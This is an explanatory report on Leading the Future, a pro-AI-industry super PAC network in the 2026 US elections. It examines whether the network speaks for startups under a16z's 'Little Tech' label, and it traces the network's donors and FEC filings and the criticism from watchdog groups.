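# Does Leading the Future speak for startups? The dispute over "Little Tech" and large AI donors

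## What Leading the Future is and where the "Little Tech" label comes from

Leading the Future (LTF) is a network of US political committees that works to elect candidates who favour light regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). Investors and executives from the AI industry launched it in August 2025, ahead of the November 2026 congressional elections. Its largest funder, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), buys stakes in young technology companies and describes its political work as a defence of "Little Tech", meaning startups. Critics say the money comes from a few very rich people with stakes in the largest AI companies. Part of the dispute is over the "Little Tech" label, which predates LTF.

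### Super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups

LTF combines two legal forms that differ mainly in how much the public can learn about their donors. One is a super PAC (political action committee), which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them, so it runs its own ads for or against them. It must regularly report its donors and its spending on each race to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees federal campaign money.

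A 501(c)(4) group, named after a section of the US tax code, is a nonprofit that may lobby and campaign for policies. It may also do some election work, as long as that is not its main activity. It does not have to publish its donors, which is why critics speak of "dark money". It must report to the FEC what it spends on advertisements that urge a vote for or against a candidate, but usually not what it spends on advertisements that only promote a policy. When a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's report names the nonprofit, but the public usually cannot trace the money any further.

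### The network and its model

LTF announced itself on 25 August 2025 in a press release, reproduced in full in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). The group said it had more than $100 million in initial funding "already committed", a figure that refers to pledges rather than money received. Its listed supporters included a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. The group planned to start work in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio and expand to the rest of the country during 2026.

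Two political consultants, one from each party, run Leading the Future. Zac Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a digital firm that works for Republicans, and was a digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign. Josh Vlasto was press secretary to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York. The group's committees are also divided by party. The spending figures below come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, an entry in the writer Molly White's campaign-money tracker.

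| Body | Legal form | What it does | Spent on 2026 races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Super PAC | Collects the large gifts and passes them on | Almost nothing directly |
| Think Big | Super PAC | Works in Democratic contests | $18.7 million |
| American Mission | Super PAC | Works in Republican contests | $16.3 million |
| Building the Future | Super PAC | Backs candidates who favour data centres; first advertisements in mid-October 2026 | $2.5 million |
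| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) group | Runs issue campaigns | Not applicable |

LTF's arms raise little money themselves. American Mission had raised $250,000 by Citation Needed's count, a small fraction of what it spent, and the rest came from LTF. In the second quarter of 2026, LTF sent $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Earlier that year it also sent $3 million to a state-level committee in Florida, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The resulting advertisements carry the name of the arm, so a voter has to go through FEC reports to trace the money from Think Big to LTF and from LTF to its donors.

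LTF's organisers set up Build American AI in the autumn of 2025 to run a multimillion-dollar issue advertising campaign, mainly in favour of federal over state regulation, as Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported. Because Build American AI is a 501(c)(4) group, the public cannot see who pays for the advertisements.

Leading the Future is modeled on Fairshake, a super PAC network that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections, with a16z among its largest donors. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a very large fund, punishing candidates who want regulation the industry opposes, and spending on allies or possible allies in both parties. Much of the intended effect is presumably on politicians the fund never attacks, since a member of Congress who has watched a colleague lose a seat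 may avoid the subject.

Fairshake's reputation rests on a few races. It spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost a Senate primary in California, and helped unseat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator and crypto sceptic (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*). It is hard to say how much the money affected either result, and Ohio had been moving towards the Republicans for years. But the industry concluded that the method worked, and LTF adopted it along with some of Fairshake's people, including Vlasto, who had been a Fairshake spokesman since 2023. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) lists further parallels, such as pairing super PACs with 501(c)(4) groups and planning to publish scorecards on politicians. It also notes that Conway gave Fairshake $500,000, then broke with it in anger over its advertisements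 against Brown. A year later he was on LTF's list of supporters.

LTF spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic House primary. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). In the general election, *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counts three competitive races that the network entered, and it lost all three. It won mostly in safe seats.

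### How a16z came to speak of "Little Tech"

In December 2023, before a16z adopted the "Little Tech" label, its co-founder Ben Horowitz announced that the firm would support political candidates for the first time. In *Politics and the Future*, Horowitz (2023) wrote that Big Tech was well represented in Washington but was "more interested in regulatory capture and preserving their monopolies", and so "technology startups need a voice". The firm would judge candidates on technology alone. Horowitz wanted AI systems to obey existing law, but opposed regulating the mathematics, computing power or research methods behind them. The post also covered cryptocurrency and biology, but did not use the term "Little Tech".

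The label "Little Tech" comes from *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), published on 5 July 2024, which defines it as "our term for tech startups, as contrasted to Big Tech incumbents". Big Tech usually means large established firms such as Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, though some critics use it for any rich technology interest. The definition of Little Tech sets no limit on staff, revenue or market value, and Andreessen and Horowitz do not say when a company stops being little. They cite SpaceX and Tesla, among others, as proof of what startups can do, though both have long been very large companies.

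Their case for political action rests on regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading firms bend the rules to their own advantage. They argue that every dominant company began as a startup competing against incumbents with better-known brands, more customers and more money. Once on top, it enters politics to protect its position, seeking "a wall of laws and regulations" that it can afford to comply with and a newcomer cannot. When this succeeds, they say, the government enforces a monopoly or cartel, competition fades, and the economy stagnates.

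They cite US productivity growth as a sign of stagnation, saying it is lower after fifty years of computers and the internet than it was before the 1970s. They do not show that capture caused the slowdown, and economists have proposed many other causes. It is easier to accept the narrower claim that a fixed compliance cost burdens a company of five people more than one with a legal department. Whether a given AI law has that effect depends on whom it covers.

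Their complaints extend beyond regulatory capture. They object to investigations of blockchain companies, similar treatment they expect for AI, pressure on banks to drop startups as customers, and government purchasing that favours big incumbents. They also object to regulators blocking large companies from buying startups, and to a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, which they say would kill startups "and the venture capital industry that funds them". These last two complaints have little to do with rules that shield incumbents. Selling to a large company is one of the main ways founders and their investors get paid, so on acquisitions the interests of Little Tech, as a16z understands them, align with those of Big Tech.

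Near the start, Andreessen and Horowitz write the sentence that matters most for the dispute over LTF: "Our political efforts as a firm are entirely focused on defending Little Tech." They add that they stay out of fights that do not directly concern it. They say they will support politicians who support Little Tech, oppose those who oppose it, and work in good faith with the undecided, regardless of party. This is close to the method of Fairshake, which a16z was already funding. Karpf (2024), in *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, put the firm's gifts to political committees since the December post at nearly $50 million, most of it to the crypto network.

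Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024) reported that later in July 2024 the two founders endorsed Donald Trump and warned that the Biden administration's regulators threatened to crush "Little Tech".

Since then a16z's staff have tended to use the term for very small companies, though the definition has no upper limit. In the firm's 2025 podcast episode *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, speaks of "the startups and entrepreneurs" and "the smaller builders", and contrasts five people in a garage with a trillion-dollar company. The firm's *Inside Little Tech* describes the average team as two to three people working around a kitchen table. Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, names Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Google as the companies that a startup building AI models would have to compete with, which suggests that the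 term excludes them.

That puts OpenAI among the giants, which is awkward for a16z because OpenAI's president is one of LTF's founding supporters. Critics use the term "Big AI" for the small group of companies, executives and investors that build or finance the leading AI models. The term doesn't depend on size and can include an investor that also owns stakes in many startups, so a16z can be both a supporter of Little Tech and a member of Big AI.

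### Who applied the label to LTF

LTF appears never to have claimed to speak for Little Tech. In its launch release, headed "AI Industry Launches 'Leading the Future'", the group describes itself as a coalition of "leading AI companies and innovators" that aims to be the "political and policy center of gravity for the AI industry". The release doesn't use the phrase "Little Tech", and it mentions startups only once, in Vlasto's biography, among the clients Vlasto has advised. Its arguments are about economic growth, national security and keeping ahead of China.

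The group's later statements are similar. On its website at the time of the launch, LTF promised "a positive, forward-looking agenda for AI innovation" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Moffatt and Vlasto told the press they would counter people who want to slow AI down. In July 2026 the group's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, spoke to Axios about "pro-innovation champions". After the November losses, LTF told reporters it was committed to several election cycles. None of these statements distinguishes small companies from large ones. Someone at LTF may have used a16z's phrase "Little Tech" elsewhere, but a group that wanted to be known for defending startups would hardly have left them out of its founding announcement.

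The label is therefore applied to LTF by inference from its main funder. If everything a16z does in politics is for Little Tech, and a16z funds LTF, then LTF must be for Little Tech too. At most, this explains why a16z gives. It does not bind Moffatt and Vlasto, and it is not evidence of what the other donors want, since they never endorsed the 2024 essay.

McCune came closest to publicly connecting the two in the same 2025 podcast episode. Congress had recently rejected a moratorium on state AI laws, and McCune partly blamed the defeat on an industry that was "not organized well enough". McCune said the industry needed to explain the issues better, find common ground "between big, medium, and little", and build political strength, which was part of the reason for the gift to LTF. So even in an episode about the Little Tech agenda, a16z's head of government affairs presented LTF as part of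 a joint effort with the large companies.

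## The case that it speaks for startups and the case that it does not

LTF has not claimed to speak for startups, so the argument that it does has to come from a16z, whose staff make that argument about the firm's political work in general. They came closest to making it about LTF at the launch in August 2025, when McCune wrote on X that "builders" need "a voice at the table" (Fortune, 2025). "Builders" could mean the founders of a two-person startup or the whole staff of OpenAI.

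### The argument from a16z

Large technology companies have long had lobbyists in Washington and the state capitals. In a September 2025 episode of a16z's podcast, McCune credited some of them with good work on behalf of the whole industry, but said that nobody worked specifically for smaller companies, whose interests sometimes differ. Perault, who worked at Facebook from 2011 to 2019, described an "empty seat" in policy discussions, where one participant proposes a disclosure requirement, others add a little more, and nobody asks how it would work for a company that has no one there.

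Perault's main example is the set of voluntary commitments that a handful of leading AI companies negotiated with the Biden White House in 2023. Those companies helped decide how developers should build the most advanced models, while all other developers and future startups were absent. McCune also recalled a meeting, which Andreessen and Horowitz have often described, where officials expected only two or three companies to be able to compete in AI and wanted to control them tightly. This is a16z's account of a private conversation, but if officials did think that way, startups had good reason to want someone to represent them in Washington.

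A related argument is that compliance costs weigh most on small companies. Perault said that many companies in a16z's portfolio have no general counsel, head of policy or head of communications, which made Perault's job harder because there was often nobody at the company to work with. Startups without such staff have good reason to want a representative, but they also give the representative few instructions, so the representative has to decide much of what they want.

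Lawmakers can try to meet the objection about costs by exempting small developers. Perault said people often try to reassure a16z that a proposal would cover only three, five or seven companies. This does not reassure the firm, because it wants many companies to compete in building the most advanced models. The argument then shifts from small companies to those that hope to become large, which are probably few. Perault called competing with the largest developers "unbelievably challenging" because it takes so much data, computing power and expensive staff. Most AI startups instead build products on other companies' models.

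Even if startups need a representative, that doesn't establish that it should be a venture capital firm. The argument for choosing one is that it owns shares in young companies and makes money when they succeed. Perault added that a16z's funds run for ten years, so the firm gains nothing from a market that does well for six months and then collapses because people have bad experiences with AI products. McCune tells lawmakers that the firm's interests match those of the United States, while admitting that this sounds like "pitching my book", a trader's phrase for recommending what one already owns.

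The list of LTF's first supporters gives this reasoning some backing. Three of them invest in startups for a living, including Conway and Lonsdale, whom Georgia CEO's text of the launch release names with their investment firms, SV Angel and 8VC. Another supporter, Perplexity, is itself a young company, though investors value it in the billions.

However, a venture fund usually earns most of its return from a few very successful investments, so it can gain from a policy that helps its biggest holding even if the policy does nothing for the rest or hurts them. A ten-year horizon does not make an investor neutral between companies. And a16z has no particular reason to defend startups it has not funded, some of which compete with those it has.

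Venture investors also disagree with one another. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused the AI developer Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" that was stifling startups. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and favours more regulation than LTF does. Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture firm Greylock, defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys" and disclosed that Greylock had invested in it, according to Fortune (2025). Investors' views on AI policy seem to depend at least partly on which companies they have invested in.

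The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the industry's trade body, shares a16z's concern about startups. In *Artificial Intelligence*, it argues that a patchwork of state rules could make it harder for startups to compete, raise capital and grow. It supports "targeted" preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject, along with a national strategy that addresses the safety of the most advanced models. McCune (2025) complains of insincerity in *The Precautionary Empire*, describing a senator who praised entrepreneurs at a hearing and later that week proposed a law that would have made it nearly impossible for them to compete. McCune does not name the senator or the bill, so readers cannot judge whether the description is fair.

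Moffatt and Vlasto do not base their case for LTF on the needs of startups. At the launch they described a "vast force" trying to slow AI down and presented LTF as the "counterforce", Fortune reported. They said they wanted "sensible guardrails" rather than deregulation, according to The Decoder's *Tech investors and AI firms are launching a US political network*. In April 2026 they told Axios that they judged candidates on their commitment to a national framework that creates jobs and protects users, families and communities.

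The two groups sound alike on regulation. McCune could not think of a case in which a16z had argued for no regulation at all. The firm argues that the government should punish harmful uses of AI, such as using it to break consumer protection or civil rights law, and should leave the development of models alone. Perault complained that most people hear only the part about leaving development alone.

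### What the critics claim

Critics of LTF make three claims that are better kept apart: that the donors are very rich, that their interests differ from those of startups, and that someone has used the "Little Tech" label to hide the difference. A reader can accept the first claim without the second, or the second without the third.

Nobody seriously disputes that the donors are large. Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, says in *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) that the money comes from "a handful of ultrawealthy investors". Its longer September study, *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), uses "Big AI" broadly, to include executives and investors as well as companies, and names Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz as members. It also names Anthropic, which is on the other side of the dispute over regulation.

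Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (June 2026) classes LTF as a "corporate supremacist" super PAC, which it defines as one that puts the interests of its business backers above either party or any candidate. It puts Fairshake and Win for America, a sports betting group, in the same class. It also identifies a16z as the source of about two-thirds of the money LTF had received by the end of March.

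This evidence establishes who funds LTF, but rich donors can still fund something that benefits small companies. To show that LTF does not speak for startups, critics would have to show that its donors want something startups do not, and few try. Critics mostly contrast the industry with the public.

In April 2026, the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, and 13 other organisations urged five House Democrats whom LTF had endorsed to disavow its support. The signers of the letter included Common Cause, Friends of the Earth and several groups of parents concerned about children's safety online. They argued that preemption would remove state protections for children, creators and consumers, and that LTF's agenda would pass AI's costs to the public. They also objected to "the concentration of power in a handful of technology companies", which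 is close to a16z's complaint about incumbents. But the letter does not mention startups, and no startup or startup association signed it.

Campaign Legal Center objects that political money drowns out "everyday Americans", and Public Citizen says corporations want officials to put profit ahead of voters. If these critics are right, Leading the Future could be bad for the country even if it represented startups perfectly, so their objections do little to show whether it represents them.

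Karpf, who studies digital politics at George Washington University, attacks the "Little Tech" label in a July 2024 essay for Tech Policy Press. He argues that a16z is best understood as an investment portfolio. He says the firm opposes Big Tech only where Big Tech competes with companies it owns, and is happy for the same giants to buy those companies. This identifies a way an investor's interests could differ from those of startups as a group. However, the essay appeared 13 months before LTF existed, so it is evidence about a16z's motives and not about anything LTF has done.

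Part of Karpf's argument supports a16z. If the firm spends money to help the companies it has invested in, and many of those are startups, then some startups benefit. The evidence in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026) also partly supports the firm. This survey for the Midas Project, a watchdog group, covers 18 of a16z's investments, including a bot farm that passes off AI-generated advertisements as posts by real people, companion apps that Johnston links to suicide, and gambling platforms that try to get around existing law. Johnston objects that a16z wants to write the rules for businesses like these. But they are startups, and light rules would presumably suit them. Johnston's objection is a reason to doubt that the public should want what these startups want, but it doesn't show that a16z fails to represent them.

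The claim that the label hides something has the least support. Karpf, writing about the firm's own agenda, called the "Little Tech" language "window dressing" and the agenda "a VC wish list". Mike Masnick, who founded the technology blog Techdirt, wrote in June 2026 about the two founders' support for Donald Trump in 2024. He said the phrase had always rung hollow because Andreessen has sat for years on the board of Meta, "the most anti-little tech company around". No critic appears to have accused LTF itself of using the "Little Tech" label, as one would expect if it has never used the phrase.

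Critics accuse the LTF network of concealment. Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC in May 2026 that Think Big and American Mission were routing payments through shell companies to hide how they spent their money. The same month, The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) accused Build American AI of paying social media influencers to spread its message without disclosing the payments. Both allegations are serious, but neither involves pretending to be a startup group.

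### How accurate the critics' labels are

The critics' slogans often name companies when the donors are people connected with those companies. The Bleeding the Future campaign, whose organisers previously ran QuitGPT, a boycott of ChatGPT, goes furthest. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* opens with "ChatGPT & Palantir built a SuperPAC", though further down the page it correctly names Brockman, Lonsdale and Andreessen. The table compares this wording with other common descriptions. The campaign has gathered more than 50 organisations to ask politicians to refuse LTF's support, and Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts is among those who have pledged to do so.

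| Description | Used by | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| "Big Tech AI super PAC" | The Tech Oversight Project and its co-signers | Poorly, in the usual sense of Big Tech. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were not among LTF's launch supporters. |
| "ChatGPT & Palantir built a SuperPAC" | QuitGPT | Wrong as worded. ChatGPT is a product, and Lonsdale is a co-founder of Palantir, not the company. |
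| "OpenAI, Palantir, and Andreessen Horowitz-funded" | The Tech Oversight Project | Right about a16z, which gave as a firm. LTF denies receiving money from OpenAI. |
| "Corporate supremacist" | Public Citizen | A judgement, but the count behind it separates corporate gifts from personal ones. |
| "Big AI" | Campaign Legal Center | Well, because the definition includes executives and investors. It fits Anthropic too. |

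"Big Tech" is the most common of these descriptions. Public Citizen's *Money in Politics Reforms Have Never Been More Necessary*, published the week of the launch, uses the phrase "Big Tech's money", and The Tech Oversight Project has called Andreessen and Horowitz "Big Tech executives". Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group that tracks LTF's spending, uses "Big Tech Super PAC" in a headline and then describes LTF more precisely as "bankrolled by co-founders from OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz". Andreessen's seat on Meta's board does link him to Big Tech, but Meta has its own super PACs. The Nation (2026) lists those separately from LTF, which it attributes to OpenAI as a corporation. Cooper (2026), in the American Prospect, similarly writes that "the big AI companies" are setting up super PACs.

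Public Citizen's figures allow a rough check on the claim that OpenAI and Palantir fund LTF as companies. The group counted $50.1 million in corporate gifts to LTF up to the end of March 2026, of which $50 million came from a16z, leaving about $100,000 from all other companies combined. The count covers only the super PAC, not Build American AI.

OpenAI's role in LTF is unclear. The company says that Brockman gave in a personal capacity, and its chief political strategist, Chris Lehane, said of LTF, "That's not OpenAI". The Tech Oversight Project replied that LTF was Lehane's own idea. Public Citizen cites an earlier Wall Street Journal report that Brockman and Lehane were both involved in starting it. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told a reporter in May 2026 that four entities funded the project and "OpenAI is just one of them", according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being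 consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Leamer later said that "the corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Moffatt and Vlasto.

LTF's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, answered that neither LTF nor any affiliated super PAC or nonprofit had ever received money from OpenAI. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, as the critics do. Hunt's denial may well be true, but the public has no list of the nonprofit's donors to check it against.

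Whether the money comes from OpenAI or from Brockman personally matters for accuracy and for OpenAI's responsibility for what LTF does. It matters less for whether LTF speaks for startups, because Brockman's position depends on OpenAI's success either way, and OpenAI is one of the firms that Perault says startups have to compete with.

### The replies, and the rival network

McCune's answer to complaints about money, given on a16z's podcast, is that the industry's political spending is "dwarfed" by what the effective altruism movement, whose donors have paid for much of the work on AI risk, has spent over ten years on think tanks and nonprofits. McCune said the firm is "playing catch up" and has to be a "counterforce", the same word that Moffatt and Vlasto had used. McCune gave no figures, and the comparison is between a decade of research and advocacy and a much shorter period of political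 spending. Sledge found that LTF's network was the largest AI network in the 2026 elections, so it was not behind in those elections.

This reply also shifts who the opponent is. In the 2024 essay, a16z defends startups against large incumbents, but McCune justifies the spending mostly as a response to people who fear AI. A group formed to counter AI safety advocates can easily include OpenAI's president.

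Defenders of LTF can also point out that its main rival has a large AI company behind it. Public First, a network of super PACs that supports tighter regulation, launched some months after LTF to oppose it. Citation Needed describes Public First as funded chiefly by Anthropic and notes that critics suspect the company of promoting policies that suit its business. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) that LTF was a direct response to Anthropic, which had tentatively supported an amended AI safety bill in California in 2024 and then endorsed further state legislation.

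Anthropic denies that it wants to hold back smaller developers. It argues that transparency rules should apply only to companies that build the most powerful models, and that its policies would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company proposed an early version of the exemption for smaller firms in California's SB 53, a law that requires large developers to publish their safety procedures. This responds directly to the charge about startups, though Perault's objection to rules that cover only a few companies would still apply.

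The comparison with Anthropic is fair up to a point. Large AI donors fund both sides, and critics who object to such money in principle should object to both, as Campaign Legal Center does. QuitGPT calls LTF "the worst of the worst" and directs its pledge at LTF alone, which makes sense if it objects mainly to LTF's policies. But a large company's support for Public First does not make LTF a voice for startups. It could just as well mean that two groups of large AI interests are fighting each other and that startups have little say in either.

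The two networks also receive their money differently. LTF's donors give to a super PAC, whose purpose is elections, while Anthropic gives to Public First Action, the other network's nonprofit, on the condition that its donations do not go towards electing any candidate (Anthropic, 2026). The condition may matter less than it seems, since a nonprofit whose education work is paid for can spend other donations on politics. Public First Action passes money to three super PACs, and if it keeps to the condition, that money comes from other donors. Anthropic is its only publicly named donor, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*, so the network that favours more AI regulation is less open about this part of its funding than LTF's super PAC.

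## What the donor disclosures show

Three households supplied almost all the money that Leading the Future's super PACs have reported. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave $75 million between August 2025 and February 2026, and all other donors together gave $850,000. The table combines the dated gifts in Citation Needed's tracker with two other accounts of the FEC reports, from the news site NOTUS (2026) and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. It leaves out transfers between the network's committees.

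| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 | Marc Andreessen | Leading the Future | $12.5 million |
| 22 August 2025 | Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $12.5 million |
| 12 September 2025 | Greg Brockman | Leading the Future | $12.5 million |
| 12 September 2025 | Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $12.5 million |
| 21 October 2025 | Ron Conway | Think Big | $500,000 |
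| By 31 December 2025 | Lonsdale Enterprises | American Mission | $250,000 |
| By 31 December 2025 | Perplexity | Leading the Future | $100,000 |
| 11 February 2026 | Marc Andreessen | Leading the Future | $12.5 million |
| 11 February 2026 | Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $12.5 million |
| **Total** | | | **$75.85 million** |

The list is probably complete up to the end of March 2026, because the amounts add up. Leading the Future's *FEC Form 3X* for August to December 2025 lists $50.1 million in contributions, which is the sum of four gifts of $12.5 million and Perplexity's $100,000. (It also lists $210,579 in other receipts, presumably interest.) Axios reported that the $25 million LTF raised in the first quarter of 2026 all came from the a16z side. So no other startup gave to LTF's main super PAC in that period, and neither did Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or OpenAI.

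The party arms' funding follows the same pattern. Think Big declared $5.5 million for 2025, with $5 million transferred from LTF and the rest given by Conway. American Mission's only outside gift came from Lonsdale's company. Citation Needed gives a higher total for the network, $80.8 million, but it adds up the committees' totals and so appears to count LTF's transfer to Think Big twice.

Donations to LTF seem to have stopped after February. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) says that LTF reported no new donations for the third quarter of 2026. In early December, Citation Needed's tracker listed LTF's receipts at $75.1 million, the same as at the end of March, though it may not yet have included the post-election reports due on 3 December.

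Those reports matter most for Building the Future, which had declared no donations by the end of September but began advertising in mid-October. The money most likely came from LTF, which had plenty of cash, but it could have come from a new donor.

### The firm or its founders

Accounts differ on whether a16z or its founders gave the $50 million. LTF names the firm among its main donors, and Public Citizen counted the money as a corporate gift. But NOTUS reports that the two founders gave "personally" in 2025. Transformer, whose entries link to the FEC records, lists all their gifts as individual donations and a16z as their employer. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) also attributes the February money to the founders.

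The donors of record are Andreessen and Horowitz. The disagreement may come from FEC rules, which attribute a partnership's gift to both the partnership and its individual partners.

If the gifts were personal, Public Citizen's total for corporate money falls to Perplexity's $100,000, and a16z did not formally give as a firm. In that case, the headline of The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) names a16z instead of its founders, as it does with OpenAI and Palantir.

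The three companies have behaved differently, however. Fortune reported that when LTF launched, a16z's head of government affairs described what the firm aimed to achieve through it. OpenAI has insisted that Brockman's gifts were his own. It is reasonable to treat the $50 million from a16z's founders as the firm's political money, though the gifts are not in the firm's name.

### How small the other donors are

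Andreessen and Horowitz gave 65.9% of the $75.85 million, the Brockmans 33.0%, Conway 0.7%, Lonsdale 0.3% and Perplexity 0.1%.

By these shares, Lonsdale is not a major funder. QuitGPT presents LTF as the work of Brockman, Lonsdale and Andreessen, "among others", but the others include Horowitz, who gave a hundred times as much as Lonsdale's company. Campaign Legal Center's summary of a complaint against the network singles out "the leaders of OpenAI and Palantir" among the donors, which also makes Lonsdale seem more important than the receipts show. The super PACs have reported no donations from Palantir itself.

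LTF is partly responsible for the confusion. It listed Lonsdale as a launch supporter and in January 2026 named him among its main donors. He may have given more to Build American AI or helped in ways that don't involve money. But on the public record, he is an early supporter who gave a small amount to one arm.

Conway gave twice as much as Lonsdale's company. Jay Carney, who works for Conway, said in October 2026 that Conway regretted ever giving money to the operation, Hashim and Irwin report. Conway had earlier fallen out with Fairshake too.

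Perplexity is the only startup among the reported donors, and its gift seems to be no more than a gesture of support. The only other business that gave directly to LTF is Lonsdale's company, which serves an investor.

Another way of grouping the donors favours a16z. Andreessen, Horowitz, Conway and Lonsdale all invest in startups, and together they gave 67% of the money. If investors are the natural representatives of young companies, as a16z argues, then those representatives supplied two thirds of LTF's reported funding. The lack of startup donors does not refute this, because most startups have better uses for their cash than a super PAC. But it does mean that startups have no influence over LTF as donors, so they could not threaten to withhold money if its leaders had to choose between what startups wanted and what Andreessen, Horowitz or Brockman wanted.

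### Why the announced totals are higher

LTF has consistently announced more money than its super PACs have reported receiving.

| Announcement | Announced total | Outside gifts received by the super PACs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, at the launch | More than $100 million | About $25 million | About $75 million |
| January 2026, for the end of 2025 | $125 million | $50.85 million | About $74 million |
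| April 2026 | More than $140 million | $75.85 million | At least $64 million |

At the launch, the difference was money pledged but not yet given. Andreessen and Horowitz had made their first gifts three days earlier, and the Brockmans' money arrived 18 days later. LTF itself had said only that the money was committed, but AdExchanger's *Artificial Intelligence Goes To Washington; Perplexity Learns That Sharing Is Caring* (2025) reported that the network "has already received more than $100 million", about four times the true figure. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* described the network as launching with more than $100 million "in funding", which could mean money pledged or money received.

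*The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*, which appeared before LTF's first substantive filing, divides the launch figure of "more than $100 million" into $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz and $50 million from Brockman. Adding the three smaller gifts gives $100.85 million, which closely fits the launch figure. Andreessen and Horowitz paid half their share in August 2025 and the rest in February 2026, while the Brockmans paid half of theirs.

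The January figure is harder to explain because it also covers affiliated nonprofits. According to NOTUS, LTF said that the whole operation had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million in cash. If $50 million of the total was still unpaid pledges, about $24 million remains unexplained. The cash figures leave a similar gap. LTF's super PACs held $49.6 million at the end of the year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026), so about $20 million of the $70 million must have been elsewhere, most likely at Build American AI. LTF has not published a breakdown that would confirm this reconstruction, but the two estimates are fairly close.

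Little of the nonprofit's money can have come from LTF's reported 2025 receipts. NOTUS lists transfers of $5 million each from LTF to Build American AI, Think Big and American Mission. But LTF had taken in $50.3 million and still had $39.3 million on 31 December, so only $11 million had left its account, which would cover two of the three transfers and about $1 million of other spending. If Build American AI had around $20 million, most of it presumably came directly from donors the public cannot identify.

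Between January and April, LTF's announced total rose by around $15 million, although the a16z founders alone paid in $25 million during that time. The January total must therefore have already included at least part of their February gift. This suggests that the money LTF announces as "raised" includes pledges not yet paid.

Other organisations have repeated the announced totals as if the money had already been received. In May 2026 Campaign Legal Center wrote that the network had "raised over $125 million", when its super PACs had reported raising about $76 million. An article reposted by News Times (2026) ties $100 million to a venture firm with a large stake in OpenAI, evidently a16z. That is twice what the founders are known to have given. The extra $50 million could in principle be undisclosed gifts to the nonprofit, but the $100 million may simply be the total announced at the launch,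 wrongly attributed to the firm.

### Brockman's second $25 million

LTF said that the Brockmans had promised $50 million in all, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). On 30 September 2026, the New York Times reported that Greg Brockman would not complete the gift. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told OpenAI's staff there were no plans to give the second $25 million and that the matter had become "so much of a distraction". His statement does not rule out a later gift, but no further money from the couple has appeared.

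The decision followed months of objections from employees. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) follows the dispute through internal Slack messages. On 1 June, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave employees a preview of a blog post about the company's views on AI policy and politics. The post evidently did not settle the dispute. In August, *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reported that OpenAI workers' political donations had aligned them with their direct competitor. Hashim and Irwin say that reporting on OpenAI's links to LTF, including by their own publication, Transformer, helped provoke the backlash.

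LTF's super PACs have reported no gift from OpenAI, whose name appears in their reports only as Greg Brockman's employer. Campaign Legal Center includes OpenAI in a September 2026 list of AI companies and leaders that together gave more than $180 million to political groups on both sides of the regulation debate. That total covers many groups, so OpenAI's inclusion does not show that it gave to LTF.

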